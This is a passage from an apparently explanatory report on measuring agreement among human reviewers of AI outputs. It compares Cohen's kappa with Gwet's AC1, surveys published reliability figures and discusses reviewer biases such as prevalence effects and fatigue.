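Kappa can still be informative when most outputs are acceptable, because reviewers can achieve high agreement on such a sample by approving nearly everything. Only the outputs that at least one reviewer rejects can show whether they recognise a bad one. The skewed sample has 15 of these, and the reviewers agree on only five.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, conclude that any sensible measure of agreement has to take prevalence into account, because prevalence affects the range of possible results. If two reviewers each approve 90% of outputs, they can disagree on at most 20%, so their agreement can't fall below 80%. The same 80% would be a much better result for reviewers who each approve half the outputs, since their agreement could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

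Calculating agreement separately for approvals and rejections shows the problem more directly than kappa does. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) notes that Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested that researchers might want these figures. In the skewed sample, when one reviewer approves an output, the other agrees 94% of the time, but when one rejects an output, the other agrees only 50% of the time. In the balanced sample, both figures are 90%.

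In Gwet's example of 125 people, the two raters classified seven people as negative between them, but never the same person. Gwet expects the raters to be highly reliable and considers the negative agreement statistic contrary to intuition. However, seven cases are too few to tell whether the raters are excellent and saw almost no true negatives, or are unable to recognise one.

The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* includes a study in which researchers asked 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren, once by questionnaire and once in an interview, whether they had ever smoked a cigarette. The answers matched for 91% of the children, slightly less often than in Gwet's example, but kappa is 0.80. Twenty-five children answered no both times and only eight changed their answer, so there is plenty of evidence about both answers.

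A skewed sample also makes kappa less precise. By the standard large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced sample and from 0.16 to 0.73 for the skewed one. For small samples, even these intervals may be too narrow. In Gwet's simulation with 95% prevalence and 20 items, the usual formula gave about a fifth of kappa's actual variance. Twenty items is also the most that the Chrome guide suggests for a final check of a scorer.

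Raw agreement is a better measure than kappa for someone who wants to know how likely a colleague is to give the same answer. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* argues that doctors want to know this and therefore need an absolute measure. In its example, two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 radiographs. Kappa is 0.63 if they see disease progressing in about 37% of the images and lower if they see it in 80%, although a colleague's answer is equally likely to match in both cases.

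A developer tuning a scorer has a different purpose and needs labels that separate good outputs from bad ones. A skewed sample gives little evidence that the labels do this, so the defence of kappa seems largely right here, though a low kappa may reflect a shortage of bad outputs rather than poor reviewers. The best remedy is to collect more bad outputs, and changing the formula is no substitute. Kappa will then describe the enriched sample, so it won't be comparable with a figure from ordinary traffic.

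### Objections to AC1

Vach and Gerke mainly criticize AC1 for moving in the wrong direction as approval rates approach 0% or 100%. Chance matches become more likely at these extremes. For a fixed level of agreement, kappa falls to allow for this, but AC1 rises, from 0.80 for the balanced sample to 0.88 for the skewed one. They trace the rise to the term 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is also the probability that two independent reviewers with the same approval rate *p* will *disagree*. Gwet reaches the term by another route, so this coincidence doesn't by itself refute the derivation, but the rise in AC1 that the term produces is more damaging.

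If two reviewers each approve 90% of outputs at random, they match 82% of the time. Kappa is 0, but AC1 is 0.78. If they never reject the same output, they match 80% of the time, the lowest agreement possible with those approval rates. Kappa is then −0.11, but AC1 is still 0.76. A team using AC1 could easily mistake these reviewers for reliable ones.

Gwet's AC1 assumes that reviewers who guess do so as if tossing a fair coin, so it doesn't account for reviewers who approve out of habit. Someone who guessed this way on every output would approve about half of them. Under AC1, a much higher approval rate therefore implies that the reviewers know what they are doing. That is reasonable for specialists diagnosing a rare disease, but less so for a tired reviewer who clicks "approve" on a long run of chatbot answers.

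The simulation doesn't answer this objection. Vach and Gerke point out that Gwet defined the true value within the framework used to derive AC1, so it's unsurprising that AC1 came closest to it. They leave open whether AC1 might have a separate role, with its own scale for interpreting the results.

### Testing the statistics on real people

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, compared seven statistics using judgements whose right answers they knew. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. Each screen showed two, four, six or eight bars, and the two longest differed by one to eight pixels. The researchers paired the judgements and resampled the 9,950 pairs to build 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each. The sessions varied in difficulty, in the number of labels, and in how evenly the right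 answers were spread.

Zhao and colleagues measured true reliability by subtracting chance agreement from raw agreement. They reasoned that two people who both guess between the two longest bars will agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so they calculated chance agreement as twice the number of agreed errors.

| | Share of variation in true reliability predicted, all sessions | Average in sessions with two labels |
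|---|---|---|
| True reliability | – | 0.54 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 0.70 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.47 |
| S | 69% | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | 31% | 0.23 |

Raw agreement was the best predictor, although it was too high by 13 points on average across all sessions. Kappa, pi and Krippendorff's alpha gave almost identical results and were the worst. (With two labels, S would predict exactly as well as raw agreement, because it is the same number on another scale. It did worse in the experiment because the number of labels varied.)

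Prevalence had a large effect on kappa. Average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04 as the right answers went from an even split to a 99-to-1 split, while true reliability hardly changed. Kappa also gave poor estimates of how much agreement came from guessing. Its estimate of chance agreement fell from 63% in the easiest sessions to 51% in the hardest, while true chance agreement rose from 2% to 38%.

These results are good evidence that people guess much less than kappa's model assumes, and that they guess mainly when the task is hard. The results are weaker evidence that raw agreement is the best statistic for reviewers of AI outputs, because the measure of true reliability, like AC1, can be high even when reviewers aren't judging the outputs. Suppose two reviewers approve everything without judging it, in a sample where 99 of 100 outputs are acceptable. They agree on all 100 and share one error,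 so their measured reliability is 0.98.

The people in the experiment couldn't take that shortcut, since they had no way of knowing which answer would be common. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that raters in other tasks do expect certain answers to be common, and suggest a follow-up study. For example, a reviewer who has just approved 50 answers in a row probably expects to approve the next one.

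Zhao and colleagues also measure true reliability on a different scale from kappa and AC1. They subtract chance agreement but don't then divide by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With the experiment's averages, a statistic with kappa's formula and the correct amount of chance agreement would be about 0.64, while true reliability was 0.56. This mismatch can't explain kappa's average of 0.24, but it means that part of each statistic's error comes from how the study measured true reliability. The researchers ask for replications and list other limits, including that the task was purely visual.

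Vach and Gerke's criticism of Gwet's yardstick also applies to some extent to the one in this experiment, because both assume that guesses split evenly between the plausible answers.

### Agreement is different from accuracy

These statistics compare reviewers with each other, so none can show whether the reviewers are right. The lenient and harsh reviewers have a low kappa although both are usually right. If a third reviewer made the same errors as the lenient one, those two would have a kappa of 1 but still be wrong on 14% of answers.

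For approve-or-reject labels, there is an exact relationship between agreement and accuracy. When two reviewers disagree, one of them is wrong, and when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. So

A's error rate + B's error rate = disagreement rate + 2 × share of outputs where both are wrong

In the running example, the error rates are 14% and 18%, the reviewers disagree on 28.4% of answers, and both are wrong on 1.8%:

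14% + 18% = 28.4% + 2 × 1.8%

A team can measure the disagreement rate from the labels alone, but not the share of items where both reviewers are wrong. Disagreement therefore sets an upper limit on average accuracy, here 85.8%, but even perfect agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%. If both reviewers prefer long answers, the errors this causes will raise their agreement, and a scorer tuned on their labels may learn the same preference.

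Different statistics can rank the same pairs of reviewers in different orders. The table below uses the same 80% prevalence and assumes conditional independence, except in the last row.

| Pair of reviewers | Accuracy of each | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient and harsh | 86% and 82% | 72% | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Two lenient | 86% | 82% | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Two harsh | 82% | 71% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
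| Two lenient with identical errors | 86% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raw agreement, AC1 and accuracy are all higher for the two lenient reviewers than for the two harsh ones, but kappa is higher for the harsh pair. The harsh reviewers wrongly reject many good answers, but they approve only 10% of the bad ones, while the lenient reviewers approve half. The harsh reviewers are better at telling good answers from bad, and kappa partly reflects this. None of the columns is a general measure of label quality.

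### Why no cut-off works everywhere

Kappa depends on the sample as well as the reviewers, which makes a minimum acceptable kappa less useful. *Decision-Making Models and Interrater Agreement* calls this the base rate problem: the same diagnostic process can give different kappas depending on the mix of positive and negative cases, so results from different studies may not be comparable.

Gwet derives a formula for the size of the effect. Suppose two reviewers are each right 95% of the time, on acceptable and unacceptable outputs alike, and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5% of outputs at any prevalence.

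| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 90.5% | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 |

On Landis and Koch's scale, the same two people go from "almost perfect" to "slight". A kappa cut-off of 0.60 would accept their labels for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and reject them once the chatbot improves to 95%. Reviewers who differ in accuracy can also have the same kappa. A kappa of 0.61 corresponds to 95% accuracy at 90% prevalence but 89% at 50% prevalence, and kappa is an even weaker guide to accuracy if the reviewers share errors.

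Psychiatric researchers struggled with this problem in the 1980s. *Kappa and base rates* reports that Grove and colleagues advised against using kappa when 5% of cases or fewer are positive, which ruled it out for most studies of the general population. Spitznagel and Helzer then recommended Yule's Y instead, saying it was effectively independent of prevalence over the range typical in psychiatry. But they had already shown that when sensitivity and specificity are fixed, Y falls as prevalence approaches 0% or 100%, just as kappa does.

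Switching to AC1 doesn't make the conventional cut-offs reliable either. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) tested the two statistics on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. The same ratings had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also advises against it. Because AC1 has no established scale of its own, *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of markings in baby teeth, reports a version of kappa alongside it.

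A more promising approach starts from the errors that a particular task can tolerate. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues did this for time measurements taken from videos in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (2018). They averaged the results of three experts to make a reference set of 300 measurements, then added different amounts of systematic and random error to simulate 4,900 other evaluators. They could then work out how much error a given level of agreement implied for that task.

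A team labelling AI outputs can do a rougher version with Gwet's formula. If it can tolerate reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time, and about 90% of its outputs are acceptable, it should expect a kappa of about 0.61. A much lower kappa on a large enough sample suggests that at least one reviewer makes too many errors. A kappa of 0.61 or above is harder to interpret because shared errors would also raise it. To rule out shared errors, the team would need more reliable verdicts on some of the outputs.

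## How reliable are human quality labels?

Published agreement figures for human quality labels range from worse than chance to nearly perfect. They are based on different tasks, samples and statistics, so they can't be ranked. They may also overstate how well reviewers generally agree, because many research teams publish no agreement figures. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a survey of 135 papers on machine-written text, only 18% of which analyzed agreement at all.

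### Criteria with checkable answers

Reviewers tend to agree well when they only have to judge whether a text contains some specific thing. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, wrote criteria for unhealthy social behaviour by chatbots, such as claiming to have a body or offering unsolicited praise. Two of six annotators judged whether each of 90 chatbot replies violated a single criterion. The pairs agreed on 80 replies (88.9%), with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply that the rarer label made up a little over a third of the total, so the sample was fairly balanced.

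The 95% confidence interval for that kappa is roughly 0.62 to 0.90. The three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.93, 0.70 and 0.63, but the two annotators in each pair both labeled only 30 replies. The best pair disagreed on one reply and the worst on five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a second study with 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine criteria, annotators agreed on 86.7% of replies (kappa 0.73). Agreement varied a good deal by criterion, with 95% on whether the chatbot had invented personal details (kappa 0.90) but only 75% on whether it was imitating human speech (kappa 0.47). With 20 replies per criterion, each disagreement changes raw agreement by five percentage points, so small differences between criteria mean little.

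*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because the same two experts answered several questions about the same 100 replies. In each reply, a model responded to a user who had disputed its previous answer. The experts labelled the replies independently, in a single round. The table's chance column is calculated from the other two figures, and a higher value means that the experts' answers were concentrated in fewer labels.

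| Question about the reply | Possible labels | Raw agreement | Chance agreement (approx.) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain an explicit apology? | 2 | 97% | 67% | 0.91 |
| Does it validate the user, resist or stay neutral? | 3 | 89% | 65% | 0.69 |
| Whose authority does it rest on? | 3 | 82% | 59% | 0.56 |
| What happens to the original claim? | 4 | 69% | 33% | 0.54 |
| What kind of support does it offer? | 4 | 70% | 38% | 0.52 |

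The experts agreed 13 percentage points more often on authority than on the original claim, but the kappas are almost the same because one label dominated the authority question. For the original claim, the experts chose whether the model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced it. Much of their disagreement was about how far a model had retreated. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the four labels into two, for keeping or dropping the claim, kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.67, still well below the kappa for apologies.

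The wording of the instructions also affects agreement. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten freelance annotators labelled 650 items, with at least three people on each. Human kappa was 0.80, and it changed by 0.07 when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. A gap of that size between two studies may therefore be due to wording alone.

### Expert judgements

Two 2026 studies asked clinicians to rate how AI systems respond to people with mental-health problems. Both used a detailed rubric, but their results were very different.

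In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and an AI playing a user who might or might not be suicidal. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help, as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant. Of the 450 resulting sets of three ratings, 336 (74.7%) were unanimous, 113 were split two to one, and one contained three different ratings. On average, two clinicians rating the same conversation therefore agreed about 83% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. This implies that chance would have produced about 26% agreement, so the clinicians must have used the four ratings about equally often.

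In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists each rate the same 360 AI responses on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for how clearly the AI stated its limitations, to 0.295, for active listening. Pooled over all eight scales, it was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses.

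An intraclass correlation can be low because raters disagree widely or because the things they rate are much alike. Both seem to apply here. For most types of risk, the ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' average by only about half a point on a five-point scale. But one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for stating limitations. A colleague gave 170 responses a 4 for stating limitations, and this psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. If the pass mark had been 3, the colleague would have passed those 163 responses and this psychiatrist would have failed them.

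Several things could explain the contrast between the two studies:

- Bentley and colleagues' clinicians filled in a 30-item form about particular behaviours, while the psychiatrists gave broad scores for qualities such as empathy.
- The clinicians all worked for one company, Spring Health, while Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialisms and theoretical outlooks.
- The clinicians received feedback after every 30 conversations. The psychiatrists had one 90-minute calibration session before they started.

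Neither study varied these conditions, so we can't tell which mattered most. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) offers a hint. It describes an earlier round of work on the benchmark that Bentley and colleagues tested, in which 15 clinicians agreed with one another on 36% to 48% of ratings, depending on the dimension. The comparable figure from the later round is the 83% raw agreement, not the alpha of 0.77. The developers revised the benchmark between rounds after public comment, but the conversations and clinicians also changed, so the better rubric can't account for all of the improvement.

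Training and certification don't guarantee agreement either. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) analysed ratings of mathematics lessons by 63 people recruited for their background in the subject. The raters had passed a certification exam and attended calibration meetings every two weeks, and at least two of them rated each lesson. The correlation between raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.47 across 13 criteria. Lessons are harder to rate than chatbot answers, but few teams that label AI outputs prepare their reviewers this thoroughly.

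### One expert or the average of a panel

Some of the highest published figures describe the average of several people's ratings, which is much more reliable than any one person's. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports both for 15 experts who rated transcripts of simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. For overall quality, the intraclass correlation was 0.25 for a single expert and 0.84 for the panel average. The two are linked by the Spearman–Brown formula, where *k* is the number of raters:

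reliability of the average = *k* × single-rater reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × single-rater reliability)

With 15 raters and a single-rater reliability of 0.25, the formula gives 0.83, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. However, only eight to ten experts rated each transcript, and with nine raters the formula gives 0.75. The researchers warn that the panel figures don't directly estimate the reliability of the averages they used.

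A team that collects one label per output should look at the single-rater figure. For one of the counselling scales, it was 0.03.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports far higher reliability than anything else in this section. Nine annotators rated 300 AI responses, and the reliability of their average was 0.996. Working backwards from that figure gives about 0.965 for a single annotator, which is consistent with the correlations between pairs, from 0.939 to 0.990. A mix of very good and very bad responses would help produce such figures, because raters agree more easily on large differences. It would be unwise to plan on matching them.

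### Preferences and subjective ratings

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked annotators to compare AI-written turns in everyday conversations with turns by a professional writer. The annotators rated similarity of content on five levels and of style on three, and said whether the AI's turn was a reasonable way to continue. Five annotators labelled each item. The paper gives several item counts, the most detailed of which is 30,715. All five annotators agreed on about 25% of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

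The 25% rate of unanimous agreement may be better than it sounds, depending on the question. It would be far above chance for the content question, since five people choosing at random among five equally common labels would all match less than 0.2% of the time. For the yes-or-no question it would be poor, because most of those labels were positive, and five people who each approved 85% of turns at random would be unanimous on 44% of them.

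Unanimity also becomes rarer as a panel grows. Suppose each reviewer independently gives the label that most reviewers would give, approve or reject, 90% of the time. A panel of three would be unanimous on 73% of outputs and a panel of five on 59%. The gap between the 75% unanimity among Bentley and colleagues' three clinicians and the 25% here therefore exaggerates the difference in agreement between the two groups.

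Ties cause a similar problem when reviewers choose between two outputs. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas and could call a pair a tie. Two annotators gave the same answer 44% of the time (95% confidence interval 30% to 58%) and chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one had a preference and the other saw a tie. A paper could report 44% agreement, or 90% if it counted only opposite choices as disagreement, and a reader who saw only one figure would be misled.

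Experts also disagree on subjective ratings. Haldar and Hockenmaier report agreement on SummEval, a widely used set of machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence. Kappa was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. A second round of expert labelling raised the experts' figure to 0.71. A team that collects only one round of expert labels should expect agreement closer to 0.41.

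The effect of the task is clearer when the statistic and sample size stay the same. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) revisits 14 social-science studies in which people coded texts for some concept, using 100 texts from each. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with the more reliable coding and 0.28 in the other seven. Sorting the studies by alpha guarantees some gap, but its size shows how little one can infer about the reliability of labels on a new task from their reliability on an old one.

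### Real decisions to accept or reject

Most of these studies recruited people to label data for research. Decisions that people make in their normal work are a useful check, and they are also inconsistent.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 AI-written patches for problems in a well-known coding benchmark. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project's official code. The set also included 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The four reviewers didn't know who had written each patch, and they accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%).

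This doesn't mean that maintainers make the wrong decision a third of the time, because project standards may have risen since the original decisions and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. They also thought most of the patches were nearly good enough, and on average rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. The decision to accept or reject depended largely on the last 10%, where METR thinks personal judgement plays a part. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so there is no kappa to report.

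METR used the 68% to correct its results for AI. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR divided by 0.68 and reported a score of 50%. This is the same correction that Lee and colleagues recommend for automated scorers, with a sensitivity of 68% and a false-approval rate of zero. The zero is an assumption. If maintainers also approved 10% of unacceptable patches, the corrected score would be 41%:

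0.41 = (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10)

The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 55% to 81%. That range would put the corrected score between 42% and 62%. METR states that its error bars don't include this uncertainty.

Academic conferences offer an even closer parallel to approve-or-reject labelling. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent some of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) gives the results for 166 papers:

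| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| First committee rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rates would have disagreed on 38.7%, so kappa is 0.33. Each committee agreed with about 82% of the other's rejections but only about half of its acceptances.

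Committees made these decisions after several people had read each paper, and combining their opinions did not remove the disagreement. However, a conference has limited space, so a rejection may mean only that other papers were better, whereas someone reviewing chatbot answers can approve all that deserve it.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021. Committees could mark an accepted paper as one that might be moved down, or a rejected paper as one that might be moved up. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees still made inconsistent decisions on 16.0% of papers after the researchers stopped counting these borderline cases as disagreements, so borderline papers explain only some of the inconsistency. Agreement on the best work was especially low. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for the more prestigious presentation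 slots, and only three were on both lists.

### Do people repeat their own labels?

A reviewer whose judgments change from one week to the next can't agree consistently with anyone else. A team can test for this by having its existing reviewers score some outputs twice, and researchers in essay grading and clinical diagnosis routinely run this kind of test. But Haldar and Hockenmaier found that existing benchmarks for machine-written text had no data on whether human raters agree with themselves.

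Two 2026 studies include small tests of label reliability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer used personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Strength of the first preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
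|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The participants judged what they themselves would like to receive, so a lack of expertise can't explain the changes. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Because of this result, the researchers tested their automated scorer only on the strong preferences.

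Inconsistency of this kind limits how well any scorer can do. Suppose that each person has a settled preference but departs from it with probability *e* on any one occasion. Leaving ties aside, they repeat a choice if they follow the preference both times or depart from it both times:

repeat rate = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

0.68 = 0.8² + 0.2²

A scorer that perfectly predicted everyone's settled preferences would therefore match the labels from a single session only 80% of the time. If some pairs were harder to judge than others, the limit would be lower. For strong preferences alone, the limit is about 85%, so the 72.8% accuracy of the researchers' scorer should be compared with 85% rather than 100%.

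*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rate some pairs again after a long delay with the responses in the opposite order. The two ratings matched exactly in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, and never differed by more than one point. The researchers call this high stability, which is fair if the ratings will be averaged. But if a developer converts them to pass or fail, a one-point difference can change the result.

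These tests are small, and neither used approve-or-reject labels. They still show that having one person do all the labelling would not remove all the disagreement seen between two reviewers.

### What the range supports

Human reliability varies too much between tasks for a developer to assume a typical level for a new one. The best-supported general finding is that reviewers agree more on narrow questions about visible features than on broad questions about quality. The evidence from Alnasser and colleagues is especially useful because the same experts answered different questions about the same replies. But a criterion that is easy to agree on, such as whether a reply contains an apology, can still be a poor measure of quality.

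For approve-or-reject labels, the disagreement rate also limits the measured accuracy of even a perfect scorer, because reviewers' average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. That minimum error rate is 5.6% for Huang and colleagues' 90 replies and 13% for the 2014 conference papers. A scorer that made no mistakes would therefore match the annotators' labels at most 94% of the time on average, and the committees' decisions at most 87% of the time. A score of 87% would reach the upper limit for the conference papers but fall short of the one for the replies.

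The results for single raters are the strongest argument against relying on one vote per output for subjective qualities. The psychiatrists' pooled reliability was 0.27, so by the Spearman–Brown formula, a team would need to average the ratings of 11 psychiatrists to reach 0.8. Even that average might be hard to use, since Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging ratings from psychiatrists with conflicting standards produces a score that none of them would endorse.

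## What makes a reviewer harsh, lenient or inconsistent?

A reviewer forms an impression of an answer's quality and compares it with their cut-off, the lowest quality they will accept. Signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of yes-or-no judgements, measures these two steps separately. Suppose each reviewer's impressions of unacceptable answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lenient reviewer in the running example approves half of the unacceptable answers, so their cut-off is 0. The harsh reviewer approves only 10%, so their cut-off is 1.28.

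If good answers have the same spread as bad ones, the reviewers' sensitivities imply that good answers average 1.64 on the lenient reviewer's scale and 2.12 on the harsh reviewer's. The harsh reviewer is therefore better at telling good answers from bad, as well as having a higher cut-off. If the lenient reviewer raised their cut-off to 1.28, they would approve only 10% of the bad answers, but they would also approve only 64% of the good ones, compared with the harsh reviewer's 80%, because a stricter cut-off wouldn't improve their ability to tell the two apart.

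### Vague criteria and missing expertise

When a rubric leaves the cut-off undefined, reviewers choose their own. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people saw dots that ranged from purple to blue and said whether each one was blue. Their cut-offs were similar in a round where they learned after every dot whether they were right. Without that feedback, the cut-offs varied from person to person, although people could tell the colours apart just as well.

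"Helpful" is at least as open to interpretation as "blue". In the best evidence on AI outputs, a comparison by Alnasser and colleagues, two experts agreed much more often on whether a reply apologised than on what had happened to its original claim. Reviewers with different interpretations may each be consistent, so asking them to label the same outputs twice would not reveal the difference between them. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of liberal and conservative raters who judge the tone of political content by different but stable standards.

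Missing expertise mainly affects the impression. A reviewer who can't check a drug dose has to judge the answer by something else, such as how well it reads. Training can help with both steps. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that large exam companies train and calibrate big pools of raters, many of them long-serving, and that some research has found few large differences in severity among them. AI developers often hire crowdworkers or temporary experts in smaller pools, where a few unusual raters have more influence. This comparison between industries is observational, so pay, experience or the task itself could also explain the difference.

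Reviewers also use rating scales differently. Most of the 15 people who rated summaries for OpenAI seldom gave low scores, and they gave many 7s out of 7 for accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish can't tell whether the summaries were that good or the raters couldn't distinguish between them. One rater tended to stay in the middle of the scale, which is called centrality. If a developer converts such a rater's scores into pass/fail verdicts, moving the pass mark from just below the middle to just above it will change nearly every verdict from pass to fail.

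### When bad outputs become rare

Reviewers may become harsher as a product improves. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked 84 Harvard students to approve or reject 240 short proposals for scientific studies, as if they sat on an ethics board. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

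For half of the students, ethical, ambiguous and unethical proposals stayed equally common. For the rest, the unethical share fell from a third of the first 96 proposals to about 4% of the last 72. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the other group's standard stayed the same.

Of the psychology experiments covered here, this one is the closest to approve-or-reject labelling, although it didn't use AI outputs. Levari and colleagues found the same effect with threatening faces and coloured dots. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue, even when the researchers warned them about the change, told them to be consistent or paid them to be. The researchers tested warnings and pay only with dots, so either might work better with written material.

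Later studies suggest that the effect depends on the setting. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's. It also shrank or disappeared when the remaining rare cases covered a wider range, which suggests that people compare a borderline case with the most extreme ones they have seen recently. A team could therefore try keeping some flagrantly bad outputs in the queue, though none of these studies tested this on reviewers.

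People also have a well-documented tendency to miss rare faults. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average. A reviewer with this bias would approve too many of a good chatbot's rare bad answers, whereas the ethics-board experiment predicts that the reviewer would reject too many borderline answers.

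Feedback may determine which happens. Lyu and colleagues reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, with these results for 51 people:

| | Dots that people called blue when blue became rare | Likely equivalent in reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each dot | Fewer | Missing bad outputs |
| No feedback | More | Rejecting borderline outputs |

Their explanation is that people without feedback can monitor only their own answers, so they notice that they keep saying "not blue" and start saying "blue" more often. People with feedback can monitor their errors, which are mostly false alarms when blue is rare, so they say "blue" less often. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had done the feedback round first did not widen the category afterwards.

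Feedback can't be the whole explanation. The students who classified cells received feedback only during the practice rounds, and they still missed half of the rare cancerous cells afterwards. However, the researchers also told them before each block what share of the cells would be cancerous. Either that or the practice feedback could have made them less willing to call a cell cancerous.

Teams that mix test items with known answers into the queue may shift their reviewers' standards without realising it. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback on them. The rest were unlabelled and came with no feedback, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When the feedback images had the same 20% share, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous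 cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the non-cancerous ones. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, although the share in the unlabelled images was still 20%.

### Order, fatigue and haste

A reviewer's last few decisions can affect the next one. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. All three groups tended to decide the opposite way from their previous decision, so a judge who had just granted asylum was less likely to grant it in the next case, for reasons unrelated to its merits. The tendency was stronger after a longer run of identical decisions and among less experienced people. The researchers attribute it mainly to the mistaken belief that a long run must be about to end.

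If the same happens with AI outputs, two reviewers who see them in the same order may make some of the same errors, which would raise their agreement. Giving each reviewer a different random order would prevent this, but it wouldn't make their individual decisions any less noisy.

Fatigue is harder to isolate, because a tired reviewer has also seen many more outputs than a fresh one. Resnick and colleagues list fatigue and inattention among the causes of noisy labels but do not test them. In Levari and colleagues' experiments, the groups whose mix of items never changed judged as many items as everyone else, and their standards did not shift over 240 proposals or 1,000 dots. Fatigue alone therefore did not make people harsher in sessions of that length. However, they could take regular breaks, and full-time labelling goes on for much longer.

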